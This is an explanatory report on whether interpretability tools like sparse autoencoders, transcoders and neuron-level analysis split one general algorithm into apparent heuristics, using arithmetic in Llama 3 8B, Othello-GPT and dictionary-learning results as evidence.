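# Do interpretability tools make one general algorithm look like many heuristics?

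## The question and the tools it concerns

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their answers. A network learns its procedure during training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well. Nothing in those numbers labels what they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to recover the procedure, which is to split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test it. The dispute covered in this report starts with the first step, splitting the network into parts.

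Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, correctly continues the text "226 - 68 =" with 158. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the model's internals and found many small components that each made 158 slightly more likely, but no single component that does the subtraction. One of them responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Other rules in their catalogue depend on whether the first number is even, or on the range it falls in.

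That list may reflect how the model works, or only how it was analyzed. A mechanical calculator has one wheel for the units digit, but someone who catalogued the wheel tooth by tooth would report ten parts, each active on a tenth of the inputs. Every entry would be correct, but the catalogue would not show that the teeth belong to one wheel. Other machines really are collections of separate parts. The difference matters because a general procedure should work on inputs nobody has tried, while a collection of rules fails on inputs that no rule covers.

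### Inside a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or numbers (Llama 3 8B treats every whole number up to 1,000 as one token), and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and each part adds its output to the vector it received (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). The running total is called the residual stream. An attention head copies information from one token's position to another's, for instance from "226" to the "=" sign. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream, then multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds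 the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. A neuron "promotes" 158 when what it adds to the residual stream raises the logit of 158.

A circuit is a subset of these components that together account for most of the model's performance on some task. Researchers find circuits by intervening on components. In activation patching, they run the model on a different prompt, say "21 + 17 =", save one component's activation, and substitute it while the model processes "226 - 68 =". If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the component matters. Ablation is a cruder method, in which they set the component's activation to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and see what the model can no longer do.

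Before intervening in this way, researchers must choose what to intervene on, and neurons are an awkward choice. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. These directions overlap slightly, but the interference is tolerable if only a few concepts are present at a time. If this explanation is right, the meaningful units are directions, which researchers have to find.

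### Three kinds of dictionary

The standard instrument for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small separate network that researchers train on saved activations from one place in the model. It approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f says how strongly that direction is present on the current input. A direction together with its strength is a feature. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the following quantity small:

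‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which increases with every unit of feature strength (no f can be negative), and λ sets its weight. Researchers usually measure sparsity by L0, the number of features active on an input. They also choose m, the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons, so the number of features they attributed to the layer depended on the dictionary size they chose.

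An SAE describes what a layer contains. It does not describe how the layer produced it. The transcoder, which Dunefsky and colleagues developed for that purpose, has the same architecture with a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and has to predict that layer's output:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction and the z's are its feature strengths. A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP layer while the model runs, which an SAE cannot do. Researchers use these tools routinely. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses GemmaScope 2, Google's public collection of SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

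In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built CLTs at Anthropic for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The training objective sums the prediction error over all layers and adds a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, which brings it closer to a count of active features. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

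Researchers can use a transcoder or CLT to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature contributed to other features and to the output on a single prompt. They then prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues' default setting removes about nine in ten nodes.

All these objectives reward a small error and few active features on each input, but neither term measures the number of mechanisms. A hundred narrow features, each active on a different hundredth of the inputs, incur the same sparsity penalty as one broad feature active at the same strength on all of them, because exactly one feature is on for any given input. A limited dictionary favors broad features, since features used for one topic are unavailable for another, but this pressure weakens as dictionaries grow. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a large enough and sparse enough dictionary assigns one feature to each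 data point, and they mention description length as a possibly better target than sparsity. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees CLT features are the most economical way to divide up a computation.

None of this shows that any particular list of rules is an artifact of the tool. The list for 226 - 68 consists of the model's own neurons and did not come from a trained dictionary. But Nikankin and colleagues chose to describe neurons one at a time and supplied the rule types for sorting them, and they acknowledge that people defined those types.

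### An algorithm, a bag of heuristics and a lookup table

The argument needs definitions that do not depend on the tool. A general algorithm uses the same intermediate quantities and operations on every input in its domain. A bag of heuristics is a set of many narrow rules. Each rule is triggered by some inputs, and the sum of the rules' contributions selects the answer. A lookup table is the extreme case, which stores a separate answer for each input or small group of inputs.

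Three small adding machines make the contrast concrete. All of them handle numbers from 0 to 99.

The carrying procedure adds the units digits, carries if necessary, and adds the tens. The bag of rules works by voting. It has 100 last-digit rules, one for each pair of last digits; the rule for 6 and 9 gives a vote to every number ending in 5. It also has 441 range rules. Each covers a pair of narrow bands, such as "first number between 33 and 37, second between 58 and 62", and gives a vote to the nine numbers within 4 of the rounded total, here 91 to 99. The answer is the one number that gets two votes. The stored table holds all 10,000 sums.

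| Input | Carrying procedure | Bag of rules | Stored table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 14 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 41 + 27 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Any other pair from 0 to 99 | correct | correct | correct |
| 136 + 59 | 195 | tie between all numbers ending in 5 | no entry |
| Contents | 100 one-digit sums and a carry rule | 541 rules | 10,000 entries |

Someone who tested only numbers below 100 could run every possible sum and still not know which machine was in the box.

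The carrying procedure, the bag of rules and the stored table differ partly in their intermediate quantities. The carrying procedure computes a carry and uses that same quantity in every sum that needs one. Disabling the carry out of the units column makes 4,500 of the 10,000 sums ten too low. Deleting one last-digit rule from the bag removes the answers to 100 sums, while deleting one range rule removes at most 25. Deleting an entry from the stored table removes the answer to only one sum.

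Behaviour on new inputs, shown at the bottom of the table, also helps distinguish a general algorithm from a set of heuristics, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Failure outside the training range does not prove that a network uses heuristics. The carrying procedure gets 136 + 59 right only if it can represent a third digit, and a network that has learned a perfectly general procedure for numbers below 100 may be unable to do that.

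The remaining mark is the length of the shortest accurate description. The description must be accurate about the internal steps, because "it adds" would describe the outputs of all three machines. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) formally defines a program as having a succinct algorithm if it implements one whose size grows more slowly than the program's own. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) instead says that a system memorises if its description gets longer as the number of its outputs increases, and generalises if the description stays fixed while the outputs increase without limit. An electronic adder built for numbers of a fixed width fails this strict test, because doubling the width takes roughly twice as many gates. The test is also hard to apply to Llama 3 8B, because it requires an unbounded domain and the model's single-token numbers stop at 1,000. The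 practical substitute is to compare description lengths on a finite domain.

Llama 3 8B has room to store the answer to every subtraction of whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 with a result of zero or more, so storage space is little help in deciding whether it uses a lookup table for them. There are only about half a million such subtractions. At ten bits per answer, the table would fit in under a megabyte, while the model's weights take up around 16,000 megabytes at the usual precision. Storage space does rule out a lookup table for open conversation. Choi calculates that storing a reply to every possible 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would take 10⁴⁰⁰ entries.

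The bag of 541 rules can also be described more briefly: add the last digits and keep the last digit of the result, add the two rounded numbers, and choose the number that fits both results. If a network uses one mechanism to compute those two quantities for every input, it has a general algorithm, though an unfamiliar one. If it instead contains 541 detectors that training built separately, with some missing and some misfiring, the short description is wrong and the list is accurate. An analysis that lists the rules one by one could look much the same in either case.

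### Matching outputs and matching steps

Published results often include a score for how much of the model's performance an analysis recovers, but a high score doesn't settle whether the analysis is right. Nikankin and colleagues report a "faithfulness" of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuit. They replaced every component outside the circuit with its average activation and measured how much of the correct answer's logit survived, on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with everything averaged out. The result shows that the circuit contains nearly everything the task needs. It doesn't show what the circuit does, since all three adding machines would score 1.

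Mechanistic faithfulness, the harder property, means that a substitute reaches the output by the same steps as the original. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he labels very preliminary, Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms can put a list in order, and the ordered list alone isn't enough to tell which one ran. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even if one of their own CLTs had zero error on its training data, it could have learned a different function from the original model and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. When they study a single prompt, they add the leftover error back in at each layer. This guarantees that the substitute's output equals the model's exactly, so the match provides no information about mechanism.

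Some papers nevertheless infer one property from the other. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder-based substitute for a small model agreed with the original's top prediction on 98.7% of tokens, and concludes that the quality of the decomposition cannot explain why a certain circuit failed to appear. The figure does not justify that conclusion, because a substitute can predict the same next token and still divide the computation differently.

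A better check, used in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), is to measure the error in the model's hidden states separately from the error in its predictions. Layer-by-layer agreement narrows the possibilities. Olah similarly remarks that two sorting programs whose memory has to match after every step are probably the same program. Ameisen and colleagues go further and perturb the same features in the substitute and the original model. One layer later, the effects point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect), but the discrepancies compound over further layers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is otherwise critical of substitutes, acknowledges that such experiments provide some independent evidence when researchers measure the effect in the original model.

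Even a good perturbation result doesn't settle the opening question. If one tooth breaks off the calculator's units wheel, the sums that need that tooth go wrong, as the tooth-by-tooth catalogue predicts, even though the wheel is a single mechanism. Olah's note distinguishes two complaints that people often conflate. An explanation can be unfaithful, describing steps the model does not take, or it can be faithful but needlessly complicated, as when a dictionary covers a smooth curve of number values with many separate features. He considers unfaithfulness the more serious problem, but either one can make a single mechanism look like many.

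Recent evidence also suggests that the parts on the list depend partly on the tool used to make it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons. Those features tend to reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. The others vary more between runs and do not match how the MLP layer responds to small changes in its input. Keeping only the most active neurons and adding one trained linear correction reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the layer's output worse. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves its reconstruction score without bearing on what the model does. This is a reason not to take an inventory of transcoder features at face value, but it is not evidence that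 a single algorithm lies underneath. The 226 - 68 list is also based on neurons, which did well in this comparison.

There are three main positions on this question. The first is that the tools find many narrow rules because language models contain them. The second is that the rules are decomposition artifacts, meaning that the analysis method creates the divisions. SAEs may split one representation into many features, transcoders may replace a computation with something closer to a lookup table, or tracing one input at a time may hide what different inputs share. The third is that the same network can be accurately described both as many heuristics and as one general algorithm, because its many narrow parts jointly carry out one procedure.

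## The view that models really do use many heuristics

Most of the evidence that models really use many heuristics comes from arithmetic, where an experimenter can test every pair of small numbers and always knows the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without giving any of them extra training in arithmetic. They analyzed the models' own attention heads and neurons, so the heuristics they found can't be an artifact of sparse autoencoders.

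### Arithmetic, neuron by neuron

The circuit they found in Llama 3 8B, with its recovered performance of 0.96, needs six attention heads for each of addition, subtraction and division, and twenty for multiplication. Three heads serve all four operations. One copies the first number to the position of the "=" sign, another copies the operator, and the third copies the second number. The circuit worked just as well when the researchers blocked any earlier attention that could have brought other information to the positions these heads copy from. The two numbers therefore reach the "=" sign separately, and the MLP layers there have to combine them. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the residual stream, succeeded only at that position and only from about layer 16 of 32.

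Next they patched the neurons in these later layers one at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep recovered performance high. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. Roughly 45% of an operation's important neurons were unique to it.

For each neuron they plotted the activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. Many of the plots showed bands, stripes or grids that a person can put a name to, and from these the researchers drew up five types of rule:

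- Range rules cover a band of numbers, such as results from 150 to 180.
- Remainder rules cover numbers with a given remainder. One subtraction neuron fires when the result is divisible by 8, and the tokens it promotes most include 192, 384 and 288.
- Digit-pattern rules cover numbers such as those with a 6 in the tens place.
- Identical-number rules cover pairs in which both numbers are the same.
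- Multi-result rules, used only for division, cover neurons that promote two to four unrelated answers.

A program then matched neurons to rules. For a rule that covered k of the number pairs, the program took the k pairs on which the neuron was most active and counted a match if the rule covered at least 60% of them. If the rule was about the result, the program first multiplied each activation by how much the neuron's output favoured the correct answer. A neuron could match several rules, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one.

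A match shows only that a neuron's activity follows a pattern, so the researchers also tested whether the model depends on the matching neurons. For each rule, they set all the matching neurons to zero, then ran 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it does not. Accuracy on the covered prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell by less on the others. The researchers say many answers stayed correct because several unrelated rules support each answer and because some neurons do not activate on prompts that their rule covers.

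A second experiment started from the prompt. For a prompt such as "226 - 68 =", the researchers zeroed the neurons that best fit the rules that apply to it. Accuracy dropped much further than when they zeroed the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. The model's answers therefore depend on these neurons, and the rule labels help predict which answers are more likely to become wrong when the neurons are zeroed.

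The heuristics might still have been left over from early training, with a better mechanism developing alongside them. To check, Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic by their standard, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average, and zeroing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers saw no sign of a competing mechanism. But Pythia is weak evidence here because it never learned to add well. Even at the end of training, it gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama 3 8B. A general procedure could still have emerged in a model that learned arithmetic well.

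### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

A model that relied on narrow rules might have different rules for different kinds of text. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this on three Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They posed the same sums as symbols, Python code and short word problems, ranked the important neurons for each format, and kept those that appeared in all three rankings.

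The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and shrank as lower-ranked ones were added. In Llama 3 8B, the shared neurons alone could perform nearly all the late-layer computation for addition and subtraction, as long as attention and the earlier layers were left intact. Removing the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

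They also looked for sums that the model solved in one format but not in another. They then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one.

| Operation | Failures repaired by the copied activations | Shared neurons with identical rule labels in all three formats |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | over 97% | 53.9% |
| Subtraction | over 97% | 23.5% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 20.1% |
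| Division | about 90% from word problems, less steady from code | 24.8% |

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, which fails when it is in the wrong state. The repair rates are less surprising than they look, because the copied neurons produce the answer. In the successful run they were producing the right answer to the same sum, so copying them transfers that answer to the failed run. The original fault may well lie in how earlier layers process the story or the code. The experiment does establish that all three formats share the last stage of arithmetic. If the model uses a bag of heuristics, its rules depend on the numbers and not on the phrasing.

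The right-hand column of the table gives less support to the catalogue of rules. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats. Partial agreement was much higher, since for any two formats the labels in common made up about 75% of all the labels assigned, well above chance. Some of the disagreement could come from the cut-off, because a neuron that scores 0.61 on symbols and 0.59 on code gets a label only for symbols. Even so, a neuron can evidently keep the same role across formats while its labels change.

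### What neurons and categories can still impose

Analysts who study neurons still have to make choices. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rule types themselves. They also set the 0.6 threshold by estimating false matches by hand, because there is no ground truth for what a neuron does.

A match means less when the rule is broad. About half of all number pairs have an even first number, so a neuron whose activation was unrelated to evenness would score about 0.5 on that rule by chance, and 0.6 is only slightly better. For "the result has a 6 in the tens place", the chance score is about 0.1, so 0.6 is strong evidence of a match. There are also many rules to try. The remainder rules alone include 83 each for the first number, the second number and the result. The 91% figure includes both strong and weak matches.

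The list also has no entry for a carry. A neuron that fired whenever the two units digits added up to ten or more would be the clearest sign of the schoolbook procedure, but the program would have to classify it as another type or leave it among the unmatched 9%. Nikankin and colleagues describe the unmatched neurons as having no clearly identifiable pattern, so there is no particular reason to think they include carry neurons. They also note that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently.

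A more serious difficulty is that many of the catalogued neurons may be turning an answer that is already present into a choice of token. For addition in Llama 3 8B, Naganna and colleagues list how many shared neurons fall under each rule. When the sums appear as symbols, almost four-fifths of the labels describe the result's digits, range or remainder. A neuron that fires when the sum lies between 240 and 270 either combines the two numbers itself or reads a total that earlier neurons have already worked out. Naganna and colleagues' own probe could read the exact answer more than half the time by layer 19, and the neuron for results from 150 to 180 is in layer 24. Neurons that read a finished total would look like a bag of heuristics whether the model added piecemeal or in a single operation, as in the rival account where it rotates points around a circle.

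The ablations cannot distinguish many heuristics from one general algorithm. Removing the neurons that promote results near 158 damages answers near 158 in either case, just as a broken tooth on a mechanical calculator's wheel damages only some sums. A single upstream quantity whose removal damages all sums alike would count against the heuristics view, but Nikankin and colleagues did not set out to find one.

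The probe result does not prove that the arithmetic was finished by layer 19, because a probe can pick up information that the model ignores. The probe's accuracy also kept rising until layer 29, which suggests that the late layers were still working out the answer. If the arithmetic were finished by layer 19, it would be odd for so much to depend on hundreds of neurons per layer after that point. I don't think either argument is decisive, because the data fit both a piecemeal adder and a compact adder with a piecemeal output stage.

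### Local rules in a board-game model

Research on the board game Othello comes closer to tracing a rule from its input to its effect. In Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's pieces by trapping it between two of their own. Othello-GPT is a small transformer, with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, trained on lists of moves from random games to predict which moves are legal. Although its input contains only moves, a linear probe can detect from its residual stream whether each square is empty, holds a piece of the player about to move, or holds an opponent's piece. When researchers edit the stream so that the probe detects a different board, the model predicts moves that are legal on that board.

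That left open how the network works out the board. Researchers who analysed the network in 2024, in work that Nikankin and colleagues cite as concurrent with their own, concluded that it probably uses many independent local rules. For example, one neuron fires when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's piece". A neuron in the previous layer suppresses it if B4 is empty. The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It also gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the record.

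The step from board to legal moves looked similar. Othello has 1,036 patterns of pieces that can make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that detect groups of these patterns almost perfectly, and the neurons of this kind in three of the middle layers covered 75% of the patterns. Removing one of these neurons from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it supports by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other squares by 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, so each detector contributes little on its own. Detectors in the last layer suppress moves, since removing one raised the probability of its move by 15%.

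The network's depth is a reason to expect local rules. A person would replay the game, flipping pieces after each move, but a game can last 60 moves and the network has only 8 layers, so it cannot replay the game one move at a time. The researchers still could not rule out a compact algorithm running alongside the rules. The board is also a shared intermediate quantity, which is characteristic of a general algorithm, even if local rules compute it.

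### Tests that leave the model in one piece

All the evidence so far depends on dividing a network into parts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoided this by studying how trained models learn a new task. Their idea is that a model that has learned the structure of a domain should use it when generalizing from a few examples. In Othello, they gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labelled move sequences, and checked whether the model made the same prediction for different sequences that lead to the same board.

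The transformer scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and so did an untrained network of the same design. The trained models tended to lump together different boards that allow the same next moves. However, training on Othello clearly helped in another test on the same game, which suggests that something about the board did carry over. The trained transformer identified which colour had more pieces on the board with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one.

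In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model predicted the force poorly, even though they had made the task easier by supplying two correct values from each test orbit, so that only the distance still varied.

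Vafa and colleagues next used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the transformer's predictions. It returned five different formulas, including one in which the force depends on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from a comparison method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. They conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics rather than a single law.

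That failure can't be an artifact of an interpretability tool, so it is valuable evidence for the heuristics view. But it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. All five formulas came from one fine-tuned model, sampled at different points. If the model's predictions approximate the force poorly, a formula search can easily settle on a different expression for each sample, so five formulas are not evidence of five internal rules.

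The model may also have learned a general procedure other than Newton's. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit in the training data is an ellipse. For every orbit, a network could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it without computing a force, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, give reasons to take this possibility seriously. They first traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. The encoding cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own random starting vector, so neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols. In the finished model, a linear reading of those vectors recovered position only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred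 clouds. Force depends on distance, and distance is hard to compute from a blurred map. (The map could be stored in a form that a linear reading misses, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and the model's accurate predictions suggest that it has finer information somewhere.)

They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. The networks learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did, when given a long stretch of past positions, and to represent forces, as Newton did, when given only the most recent ones. A model can therefore fail a test for Newton's law and still have a general algorithm, though these results do not show that the original model was fitting ellipses.

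The same caution applies to arithmetic errors. Naganna and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B gets 75% of multiplications right when they are written as symbols, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems. The model can therefore compute most of the products it gets wrong as symbols, but someone who tested only symbols might conclude that it lacked a rule for them.

A general algorithm can also be noisy. A carrying procedure that worked from slightly imprecise digit values would get most sums right and some wrong, even if no rule were missing. To find out why Llama 3 8B makes mistakes, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts it answered correctly with 50 it did not. The failures had more matching neurons on average, though the researchers had expected they might have too few. The neurons' combined effect in favour of the right answer was slightly weaker in the failures. Either a set of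 imprecise rules or a single procedure running on noisy quantities would produce that pattern.

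## The view that sparse autoencoders cut one representation into many features

Unlike the neurons in the arithmetic studies, the features of a sparse autoencoder come from a second round of training, which penalizes having many features active at once. On the view in this section, this sparsity penalty is enough to split something the model represents as a whole. Hundreds of narrow features in an autoencoder may therefore reflect both the model and the penalty.

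The penalty can do this in several ways, which people often confuse. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but stops firing on certain inputs, where a more specific feature fires instead. In tiling, many features each cover part of a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a quantity such as a date varies.

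### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues found splitting when they trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer. A smaller dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger one had three features for base64 text, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Suppose the layer represents each case as the sum of two directions, one for base64 and one for the kind of character. A dictionary with one base64 feature and three character features reconstructs each case with two active features. A dictionary with three combined features, each pointing along the sum of the base64 direction and one character direction, reconstructs each case with only one. The second dictionary is equally accurate and has a lower penalty, so training drops the general base64 feature even though the model has a direction for it.

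The effect is stronger when independent properties combine. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. A dictionary of nine features, such as "blue square", can do it with one active. For ten colours and ten shapes, the dictionaries would need 20 and 100 features. The larger dictionary is a lookup table of pairs, and its feature list doesn't show that blue is the same direction in a square as in a circle.

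To find out how often real dictionaries do this, Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, and if it got worse, the feature duplicated something already there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted most features by how closely their directions matched.

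Many of the added features captured new information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smallest. Others overlapped with features in the smallest SAE, and some resembled several of those at once, as they would if the larger SAE had combined them.

Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first to see whether those directions break down further. The meta-SAE described each of 49,152 features as a sum of about four out of 2,304 parts. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given a description of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled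 the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. This finding is a strong reason not to treat the number of features as a fact about the model. It is weaker evidence that the smaller parts are the ones the model uses, because the meta-SAE left about 45% of the variance in the feature directions unexplained and has its own sparsity constraint.

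### Feature absorption

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Together, the two features can be used to detect any word that starts with L. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature is still in the dictionary and looks complete.

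Their main example comes from Gemma Scope, Google's earlier collection of SAEs, for Gemma 2 models. One feature appears to detect words that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe can detect the initial S in the model's activation on that word. A feature specific to "short" fires instead. Its direction contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature does on other words, which compensates for the small component.

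Chanin and colleagues show that absorption lowers the training objective whenever one property implies another. Suppose "short" always comes with "starts with S", that both are present on a fraction p₁₁ of inputs, and that "starts with S" is present without "short" on a fraction p₁₀. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. When both properties are present, the "short" feature has strength 1 and the general feature has strength 1 − δ. The average sparsity penalty from the two features, before multiplying by λ, is

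p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so training can lower the penalty by moving δ towards 1. In the toy experiment, the general property was present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, which gives a penalty of 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. The SAE had four features for four true properties, so absorption can occur even without spare features. When all four properties occurred independently, the same SAE recovered them exactly.

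Chanin and colleagues tested several hundred language-model SAEs and found absorption in every one, though it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. A dictionary with one feature for "starts with S, except for these words" and separate features for the exceptions resembles a rule of thumb with memorised exceptions, which one might call a bag of heuristics.

In this example there is good evidence that the patchwork comes from the SAE. Removing the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing it had no significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had taken out its "starts with S" component. The model was therefore relying on the same direction for "short" as for other S-words, and the exception for "short" existed only in the SAE's dictionary.

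### Tiling a circle

Splitting and absorption both start from separate directions that the dictionary merges, while tiling starts from a continuous shape. The simplest case is a circle. The arithmetic below is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers.

Suppose a model represents a cyclical quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1. Four features, one for each direction along the two axes, can reconstruct every point exactly. Two features are active at a time, except at the four points where the circle meets an axis, where only one is active. For example, a point at 30 degrees is about 0.87 of the rightward feature plus 0.5 of the upward one.

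The alternative is to space n features evenly around the circle and activate only the nearest. If a point lies at an angle φ from that feature, the best available strength is cos φ and the squared error is sin²φ. Averaged over the feature's arc, which runs from −π/n to π/n, the error is

1/2 − sin(2π/n) / (4π/n)

If each active feature adds λ to the loss, the axis features add 2λ in total and the tiles add λ plus their error. Tiling therefore gives a lower loss once λ exceeds the error.

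| Dictionary | Features active | Mean squared error | Total at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 features along the axes | 2 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 4 tiles | 1 | 0.182 | 0.282 |
| 8 tiles | 1 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 24 tiles | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.106 |

With λ at 0.1 and only four features in the dictionary, the autoencoder should learn the axes, which describe the circle as one two-dimensional object. With eight features, it should split the circle into arcs, even though the model and the penalty are the same. With 24 features, arcs give a lower loss than the axes whenever λ is above 0.0057, so wider dictionaries split the circle more readily.

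The advantage is smaller under a penalty on summed strength, but it remains, because the axis features' strengths add up to about 1.27 on average, while a narrow tile's strength is just under 1.

### How much of a dictionary one curve can use up

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from such a circle, with a penalty on the features' summed strength. The SAEs did tile the circle, and their total loss kept falling slightly until they had dozens of features. The researchers were concerned that an SAE might use features to cover slightly narrower arcs of a common curve, leaving fewer for rare concepts.

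They treat SAE training as a problem of allocation. Concept i is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, and the SAE assigns nᵢ of its N features to it. Training chooses the assignment that minimises

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on concept i. A simple on-or-off concept needs one feature and gains nothing from a second. A curve or surface may keep gaining from more.

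Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept with n features is proportional to n^−β. If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts the SAE discovers grows in proportion to the dictionary size, N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the number of distinct concepts per feature falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, for example, an SAE with a dictionary ten times larger would discover only about 5.4 times as many concepts.

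A single curved concept is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million features in which the most common concept was a manifold with a small β and every other concept was on-or-off. The dictionary represented 3 million concepts, so about 97 million features went to that manifold.

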